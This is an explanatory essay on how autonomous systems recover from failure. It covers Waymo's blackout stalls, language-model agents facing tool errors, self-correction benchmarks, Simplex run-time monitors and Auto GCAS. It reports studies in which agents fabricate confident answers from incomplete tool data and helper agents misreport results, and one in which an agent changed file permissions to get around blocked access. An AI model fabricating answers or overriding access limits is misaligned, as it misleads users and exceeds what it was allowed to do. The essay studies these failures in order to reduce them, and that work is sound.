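On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first put the cars into service, and says they worked in smaller power cuts.

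Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car appeared to need outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them the car then drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone collecting the car. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting at dark signals. Waymo did not say how many of the stops were at dark signals, or how long the longest wait lasted.

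Even by the company's own account, requests for human confirmation overloaded the fallback. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless vehicle safety, likewise said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that too many cars had requested help at once.

This can happen suddenly when a power cut makes hundreds of cars need the fallback at once, even though it works for any one car. Suppose ten workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 829 cars each ask once an hour, the workers can keep up. If each car asks twice an hour, 1,658 requests arrive, and the backlog grows by 458 an hour. After one hour, a new request has to wait about 23 minutes. (The staffing figures are invented, and real cars would ask less often while waiting.)

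Heavy demand may not have been the only cause. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a poor connection could have delayed both the requests and the answers. Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention the networks. Without Waymo's records of when each request arrived and when a worker answered it, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

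Stopping was also a less safe fallback for the fleet than for a single car. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another. Remote workers might therefore have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The later filing mentions two cars that emergency workers moved themselves.

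Waymo has since made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can detect a failing fallback and respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which adds the power cut to the cars' model of the world and reduces how often they fall back on asking for confirmation.

Neither change removes the limit on how many cars the remote workers can help at once. An earthquake or a flood could produce a surge of requests unrelated to traffic lights, which the new alert might miss because, as Waymo describes it, it detects requests about dark signals. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A useful rule would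 require companies to test what happens when a large part of the fleet requests help at once.

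## Language-model agents: broad training and self-correction

A language-model agent works with far fewer written rules than Waymo's cars, which stopped and waited for an answer because engineers had written a rule requiring it. The agent combines a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, with ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The model writes a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request.

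Language-model agents combine modelling with recovery. The training text includes manuals, bug reports and discussions of server crashes, so the model learns something about far more circumstances than its designers could list. The agent also receives the result of each action before it chooses the next, which lets it respond to failures that nobody anticipated. But there is no specification of which circumstances the training covered or which failures the agent should be able to survive. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can handle a half-empty database has to test it.

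### When a tool call returns an error

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's cycle into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for last month's revenue. The agent plans to add up the sales in a database and writes a query. The query returns an error because the database is locked by another program.

The software adds this reply to the text, usually word for word. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the programs that run language models and pass messages to them, and found none that rewrites or annotates failed results. The model therefore has to interpret the error message on its own. It might wait and send the query again, then look for a copy of the sales data in another file if the database is still locked. It then adds up the figures and answers, and it may save a note about the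 other file for next time.

To recover from a failed request, the agent has to notice that the reply isn't the data it asked for. It then has to find the cause and adjust its plan, because a lock usually clears by itself but a missing password doesn't. The metacognitive loop went through the same steps, but its designers wrote the expectations, the kinds of failure and the responses. In a language-model agent, all of these depend on what the model learned in training. An agent may do one step well and another badly, so a developer can't tell from its overall success rate which step to fix.

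### Noticing the error

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether models noticed failures. Six models, mostly from 2025, attempted 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In four-fifths of the 1,920 runs, the test software was set to disturb one tool call. Some disturbed calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with an item missing.

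The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs where the call had worked, so some of their detections in the faulty runs may have been false alarms.

An agent doesn't have to detect a failure itself when it receives an explicit error. To catch a wrong value, it needs an expectation to compare the value with, for example that a car's fuel cannot exceed the capacity of its tank. When Kraishan told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

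Newer models have the same weakness. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 tasks in which a tool fails either explicitly or silently, and either once or permanently. If the fault is permanent, the agent succeeds by finding another route, or by stopping properly if there is none. These are the success rates of two models, in per cent, with a standard prompt and with one that prepares the model for tool failures:

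| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, once | Explicit, permanent | Silent, once | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prepared | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prepared | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The prompt made a large difference here, unlike in Kraishan's test. The two studies used different wording, models and tasks, so it's hard to say why. Gemini evidently had some ability to handle silent faults that it did not use under the standard prompt. Even with the better prompt, silent faults reduced its successes by more than a third.

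An agent that misses a fault may go on to give a confident wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks that used real files and databases, and caused nine types of fault. They sorted the final answers from 2,100 runs into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers that the agent stated as fact) and honest failures:

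| Model | Correct (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Incomplete data caused the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Agents fabricated an answer in 38 per cent of runs with incomplete data and in 15 per cent of runs where the system refused access to a file. The team then kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16 per cent when it returned a plain refusal.

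An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, but not when data were incomplete, presumably because the agents had not detected that anything was missing. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output and recalculated simple totals. It cut fabrication to 10.8 per cent and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38 to 32 per cent. The monitor started only after an error message, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data.

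### Finding the cause

None of these experiments directly scored how well agents diagnosed faults, but the agents' retries give some indication. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, some faults were persistent, so repeating the call could never work. In 129 of 1,535 runs with a persistent fault, the agent repeated a visibly failing call three times or more, as if the fault were temporary. About 11 per cent of those 129 runs ended in a correct answer, compared with 45 per cent of runs with at most one repeat. Misdiagnosis may explain only part of that gap, since agents may also repeat a call more often when they can't find another route.

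The runs in which the system denied access to a file give more direct evidence. The test normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When agents could change them, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 10 to 82 per cent, because it could identify the cause of the failure and remove it. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 0 to 4 per cent.

Outside a test, somebody may have locked the file on purpose. An agent that keeps trying after a failure can do things nobody authorised, so recovery needs limits. The block on changing permissions was one such limit, and it prevented most of DeepSeek-V4's successes on these tasks.

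### Changing the plan

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it acts or answers, and developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on 450 matched pairs of runs. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often but noticed problems 9.3 points less often. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often.

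An agent that changes its plan may still fail, either because the new plan is bad or because it lacks the tools to carry out a good one. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it left the simulated world in the same state as a run without a fault. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent agreement between two fault-free runs. This measure can miss the effects of wrong values, because an agent can misinform the user without changing the simulated world.

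Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning does help. When they stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning altogether, while Kraishan compared more reasoning with less. Kraishan also judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote afterwards, so an agent that dealt with the fault silently would have counted as missing it.

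Developers can also train agents to recover. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 project that inserted tool errors into practice tasks and raised the recovery rate from 24 to 90 per cent. The errors came from an existing catalogue of tool failures, so this training still relies partly on listing failures in advance.

### Correcting its own mistakes

When a tool fails, the agent gets an error from outside, but a mistake in its own reasoning may produce no error message. Kaynar and colleagues summarise a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, as finding that models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct themselves without outside information.

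Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether such models lack the knowledge to correct an error or have it and fail to use it. The test puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply already states that the answer is 3, and the model continues from there. The result is a score called the blind spot:

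blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

One model reached the right answer 90.6 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2 per cent of the time when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, which for this model was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent, so they usually had the knowledge to correct the error but did not apply it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89 per cent.

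Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write example answers for training tend to write polished ones, and in several standard collections the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Retraining one model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent.

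Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it, so a model that makes a mistake and corrects it can receive as much reward as one that makes none. Other models can learn to correct themselves by imitating written reasoning. Two Llama models that developers had retrained on 600,000 examples of it had blind spots 84 per cent smaller on average than the original models.

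The 64.5 per cent figure applies to errors that Tsui planted. When models were shown errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as if from an outside source, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They could therefore have corrected at least that share themselves, but they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

An agent's failed attempts stay in its context, the text that the model reads before each step, so they can affect later steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model receives a list of words with a number for each. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more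 than half of its runs.

To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled the length of the record better, and the largest were almost perfect when the record was correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern in the record, including its errors.

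Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each answer from scratch.

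Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models without reasoning training, much as restarting a computer clears a bad state. This was easy with a running total because the model needed only the latest figure. But an agent repairing a program may need a record of what it has already tried, as the ForkWorld agents needed one when they took the wrong arm.

### Two attempts at original research

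Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed agents through much longer work. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its earlier data. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both rejections.

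The agents did almost all the engineering without help. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a new experiment seemed to overturn its main finding, it rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The agents had been told to double-check, and they also caught five cases in which their helper agents had invented or misreported results. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them.

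The agents responded much less well when a hypothesis failed. The agent working on the detector tested six approaches on artificially altered data and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, compared this to "proof by example". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

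Another copy of the model reviewed these agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. In response, the agents added caveats, narrowed their claims and reran experiments, but made only small changes to the plan. They could have given the question to helper agents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

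Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the reason. Some see a lack of creativity, and others a tendency to stick to early conclusions. Part of the reason may be that a crashed machine produces an error message, and a fix is easy to confirm because the machine either runs or doesn't. When an experiment fails to support a hypothesis, the result alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis was wrong or the experiment was too weak.

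The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent made a clear improvement by finding and using a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budgeting problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to write a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as they acknowledge. Failing to write a publishable paper is not in itself a sign of brittleness, since most people would fail too. Better evidence of brittleness is that the agents repaired their experiments well but did little to change a failing project.

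### Is scale removing brittleness?

The optimistic view starts from simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* to the power *t*. Sinha and colleagues calculate the length of task that it completes half the time as

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent it is about 693, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test raises H about tenfold. Real agents break both assumptions, since early errors can make later ones more likely and some agents correct themselves, but reasoning models are less prone to compounding errors and better at correcting them. Kaynar and colleagues' results also fit this view, since the strongest agents recovered more than three times as often as the weakest.

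Sceptics reply that scale only moves failures to rarer cases. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the ability to recover from faults improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than success at ordinary tasks. The exact figure is uncertain because the effect of size depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, one Qwen3.5 model did about as well as another with one-eleventh as many parameters when there were no faults, and slightly worse when there were silent faults. With the prompt that prepares models for failures, the larger model did better in both cases, but it still succeeded in fewer than one in ten tasks with a silent fault. Increasing model size alone therefore seems an unreliable way to improve recovery.

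Better models fail less often, and training in reasoning has greatly reduced the blind spot and the effect of earlier mistakes, which size alone did not remove. But the remaining failures arise in everyday situations, such as when query results are incomplete or values are out of date. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of Kaynar and colleagues' agents, still fabricated answers in 27 per cent of runs with incomplete data. In all these failures, the agent gets no sign that something is wrong.

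Fabrications are also harder for users to detect. They made up about a third of Llama-3.1-8B's failures in that test, compared with about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku failed less than half as often, but a user would have had less warning when it did. For DeepSeek-V4 the share was 17 per cent, so fabrications do not necessarily make up a larger share of a more capable model's failures.

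## Combining a model with a means of recovery

A language-model agent has a broad model of the world and can react to the result of each action, but nobody decides in advance which failures the model should anticipate and which the agent should handle by reacting. Engineers of aircraft, planning programs and walking robots have made that decision more deliberately.

### The case for combination

The argument for combining the strategies is that every model leaves gaps, so a system needs some means of recovery, and recovery needs a model to supply expectations and predict what a response will do. Each strategy also tends to need few resources where the other needs many, so using both should take fewer resources than pushing either one to its limit.

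Gaps are certain only in open domains, and even there a gap matters only if it changes which action is best.

The claim that recovery needs a model is sound for repairs. It also applies to stopping, even though stopping needs no diagnosis, because somebody must first have judged that stopping is safe. That judgement doesn't hold in the middle of a junction, where some of Waymo's cars stopped.

It is usually more practical to model common circumstances in detail and rely on recovery for rare ones. Traffic lights are worth modelling in detail because a car meets them on most journeys. Designers cannot model everything that might fall off a lorry, but a car that brakes for any solid object will handle most of it. Relying on recovery is less practical when failures are frequent or the damage is permanent. The approach fails for circumstances that are both rare and fatal, because they are hard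 to anticipate and the system cannot recover from them.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend combining world modelling with recovery from failure, in a balance that depends on the technology, the available information and the consequences of failure. For machine learning they lean towards recovery, because engineers don't understand trained networks well enough to show that they contain no faults. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

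### What each improvement is worth

An invented example shows how the strategies affect each other. Suppose that a share *u* of a robot's tasks, 2 per cent, falls outside its model, and that these tasks fail unless the robot recovers. Recovery catches and fixes a share *r* of them, 72 per cent. (It might detect 90 per cent and repair 80 per cent of those.) An unrecovered failure costs 100. A recovery costs 1, and so does a false alarm, which happens in 5 per cent of normal tasks. The expected cost per task is

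u × [(1 − r) × 100 + r × 1] + (1 − u) × 0.05 × 1.

Without recovery, the loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2.00. With recovery, the total loss is 0.62, with 0.56 from unrecovered failures, about 0.01 from recoveries and about 0.05 from false alarms.

Now suppose the designers improve the model and halve *u*. The benefit depends on which gaps they close:

| Design | Tasks outside the model (%) | Share recovery fixes (%) | Expected cost |
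|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Recovery | 2 | 72 | 0.62 |
| Recovery, a typical half of the gaps closed | 1 | 72 | 0.34 |
| Recovery, mostly easy gaps closed | 1 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Recovery, the hardest gaps closed | 1 | 100 | 0.06 |

Without recovery, closing any half of the gaps would save 1.00. With recovery, it saves 0.07 if designers mostly close gaps that recovery already handled, and 0.56 if they close the ones it could not handle. Designers should therefore model what recovery misses. They may easily do the opposite, because an obvious failure is easy to notice both during development, when they can model it, and at run time, when recovery can handle it. For example, a developer who prepares a language-model agent only for explicit error messages leaves it exposed to wrong values that produce no error message.

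If the penalty for each false alarm were more than about 29 instead of 1, the robot would do better with no recovery.

### An untrusted controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that they cannot fully verify. This complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor hands control to a simple, verified backup if the system gets close to danger. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

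The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish a state in which nothing has gone wrong yet from a state in which the backup can still prevent it. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed *v*, the wall is a distance *d* away, and the car's strongest braking is *a*. It can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

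A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 24 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. If switching to the braking controller takes a tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 27 metres from the wall.

Engineers can calculate the safe states of a simple system beforehand. In a complicated system, the monitor can instead repeatedly simulate what would happen if the backup took over now. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions get less accurate further into the future. The designers also have to decide when the backup should return control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly back and forth, so some designs keep the backup in control until a separate release condition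 is met.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so they can retrain the main controller without repeating the proof. This is a large advantage if the main controller is a neural network. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only while the vehicle moves as its model predicts. The car in the example would hit the wall if the road were icy and the monitor assumed a dry one.

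*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup beforehand. The backup produces a series of commands that should keep the system safe, and the monitor checks the series before the system relies on it. If a new series fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighter aircraft, and the checks provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

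### Avoiding the ground

The US Air Force has used a Simplex design on its F-16s since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics given in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

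The system uses the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the ground. It does not need to detect whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

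In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor was calling "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then decided to count an activation as a nuisance if the system could have waited more than 1.5 seconds longer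 and still cleared the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. Even if those tests were representative, they would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. In service, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. Neither count includes the crashes it failed to prevent, so the counts don't give a success rate. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force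 was still expanding and upgrading it in April 2026.

The saves are good evidence that the architecture works in a favourable setting. The ground doesn't move, a map can describe it in advance, and one manoeuvre suits almost every emergency. Other aircraft are not on the map, so the developers built a separate system for mid-air collisions, which chooses from nine manoeuvres. Auto GCAS also does not activate if the aircraft is landing, refuelling or flying too slowly, or if a part the system depends on has failed. A driverless car has to avoid moving objects that no map contains, which makes monitoring much harder.

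### A planner that repairs its model

Auto GCAS returns the aircraft to safety but does not learn from the emergency. HYDRA, which Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues described in 2023, treats a surprise as evidence that its model needs changing. *NovelGym* (2024) describes HYDRA as a model-based system for the video game Angry Birds, in which players launch birds at targets. Its planner is domain-independent, meaning it can work on any problem whose objects, actions and rules someone has written in a suitable language.

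The planner uses its model to choose a shot and predict the bird's path. HYDRA then compares the predicted path with the real one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it searches through small changes to the model, such as weaker gravity, and simulates the same shot with each change. It keeps a change that makes the prediction match the real path, and the planner uses the repaired model for the next shot.

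Suppose the model sets gravity at 10 metres per second squared and the planner launches a bird at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees. Without air resistance, the predicted range is v²/g, or 40 metres, but the bird lands at 50. Reducing the model's gravity to 8 would explain this, but so would raising its launch speed to about 22.4. The two repairs predict different flight times, about 3.5 seconds for weaker gravity and 3.2 for a faster launch, so comparing the whole observed flight with each prediction can show which is right. A system that checked only the landing point might choose the wrong repair and miss its next target.

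This kind of search can change only what the model contains. If the real cause is a tailwind and the model has no variable for wind, the search may settle on weaker gravity because it fits the shot. The next shot in the same direction might succeed, which would hide the error until a shot in the opposite direction fell short.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system that learns explicit rules for how its environment changes from one step to the next. It detects a novelty when events break those rules, and can update the rules after a single observation. It then simulates the changed environment to give its policy extra training. In test environments designed for studying novelty, WorldCloner needed less real experience to adapt than reinforcement learning that used only neural networks.

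A planner may also lack an action it needs. If a robot's "move to the next room" skill fails because a door is closed, and nothing in its model describes opening doors, adjusting the model's numbers will not help. *NovelGym* describes SPOTTER, a system that learns new actions when the planner cannot solve a task with its existing ones. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), the robot learns by trial and error how to get past the obstacle, using a learning program that has access to the planner. The robot has to learn only how to deal with the door, because the planner can handle the rest of the journey. This is efficient if mistakes made while learning, such as opening the wrong door, do no harm.

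### A damaged robot with a map of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), published in *Nature* in 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues prepared a six-legged robot for damage without listing the kinds of damage it might suffer. Before it walked, they used a simulation of the intact robot to build a large map of gaits and their speeds. Some gaits relied heavily on a particular leg, while others hardly used it.

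When damage slows the robot, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for the others, changing those for similar gaits most. After one trial, and leaving out measurement error, the new prediction for a gait *x* is

m(x) + k(x, x₁) × [s₁ − m(x₁)].

Here m is the speed on the map, x₁ is the gait the robot tried, and s₁ is the speed it measured. The similarity k is 1 for identical gaits and close to 0 for very different ones.

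Suppose the map predicts speeds of 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05. If B's similarity to A is 0.8, its predicted speed falls to 0.08. If C's similarity to A is 0.1, its predicted speed falls only to about 0.23, so the robot tries C next. A and B may both rely on a leg that is broken, but the robot can choose C without diagnosing the damage.

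In the experiments, the damaged robot walked at about 0.04 metres per second with its standard gait. The gaits it found by trial and error exceeded 0.15 metres per second and were three to seven times as fast as the standard gait with the same damage. A robot arm using the same method usually adapted in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

These results are more than a decade old, but they still clearly show how an inaccurate model can help recovery. The map describes the robot before it was damaged, yet it narrows an enormous search to a handful of trials. The method fails if no gait on the map suits the damage. It also needs a safe place to practise, since one bad trial on a cliff path could destroy the robot.

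*Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) extended the method so that the robot could learn while carrying out its task instead of stopping to practise. In simulation, a six-legged robot with a map of about a million behaviours had to reach a target. Learning during the task makes recovery more useful in the field, but it also means the robot takes risks during real work.

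### Faults and habits that a backup introduces

A backup adds parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a run-time monitor can increase a system's cost, its complexity, the amount of testing it needs and the number of ways to attack it. The monitor can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. For example, with faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added checks for missing signals and implausible readings. The system doesn't act if a part it needs has failed, which leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

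Supporters of Simplex reply that the monitor and backup should be simple enough to verify thoroughly. A single roll and pull-up is much easier to check than everything a fighter pilot might do. This answer is convincing for Auto GCAS, but less so when the monitor needs a neural network to recognise its surroundings.

A backup may also make designers careless about the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues say that a backup should not replace confidence in the main controller, but they also present freedom from traditional safety standards as one of its benefits. A company under pressure could take the benefit and forget the warning. In the invented example, recovery reduced the cost per task from 2.00 to 0.62. That gain would disappear if the designers relied on recovery and let the share of tasks outside the model grow from 2 to 6.8 per cent.

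Measuring how often the backup acts is a partial remedy, because a rising count suggests that the main controller is getting worse, even if nobody has been hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend tracking smaller warning signs. For example, a driverless car might be designed to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Frequent breaches by one car could mean that its sensors are dirty, while breaches across the fleet would suggest a design fault. Monitoring can't guarantee that the company will act on these figures.

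### Shared blind spots

The most serious objection is that the monitor and the main controller may fail together from a shared cause. As with any fallback, the protection can then be much weaker than one would estimate from their separate failure rates.

Copies of the same software are especially likely to fail together, because they contain the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors. This reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing cannot feasibly establish that failures are independent, though it can support modest confidence.

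They criticise several proposed safety systems for driverless cars because the systems check the car's planned movements against the same model of its surroundings that the main controller uses. If that model omits a pedestrian, neither the plan nor the check will account for the pedestrian.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how such a picture can go wrong. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and alternated between the two before switching to "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A monitor relying on that software's output would have had the same problem.

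Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the safety system its own, simpler model of its surroundings, in which every object is an obstacle to avoid by a wide margin. Such a system would not have had to decide whether the woman was a vehicle or a bicycle, but it might brake hard for an empty cardboard box.

### Layers of guards and smaller domains

Bloomfield and Rushby address this trade-off with an arrangement borrowed from nuclear power. A plant's ordinary control system runs it efficiently. A second system intervenes when the plant starts to leave its safe range, and a third shuts it down if necessary. Engineers need very strong evidence only for the shutdown system. The second system is still useful because it makes disruptive shutdowns rarer.

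In a driverless car, the second layer could use machine learning with different sensors or training data from the main controller. The main controller might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The second layer might treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that the final layer, a conventional emergency brake, would not have to act. The argument for safety would depend on the brake, so the second layer could be useful even if nobody could prove that its failures were independent of the main controller's.

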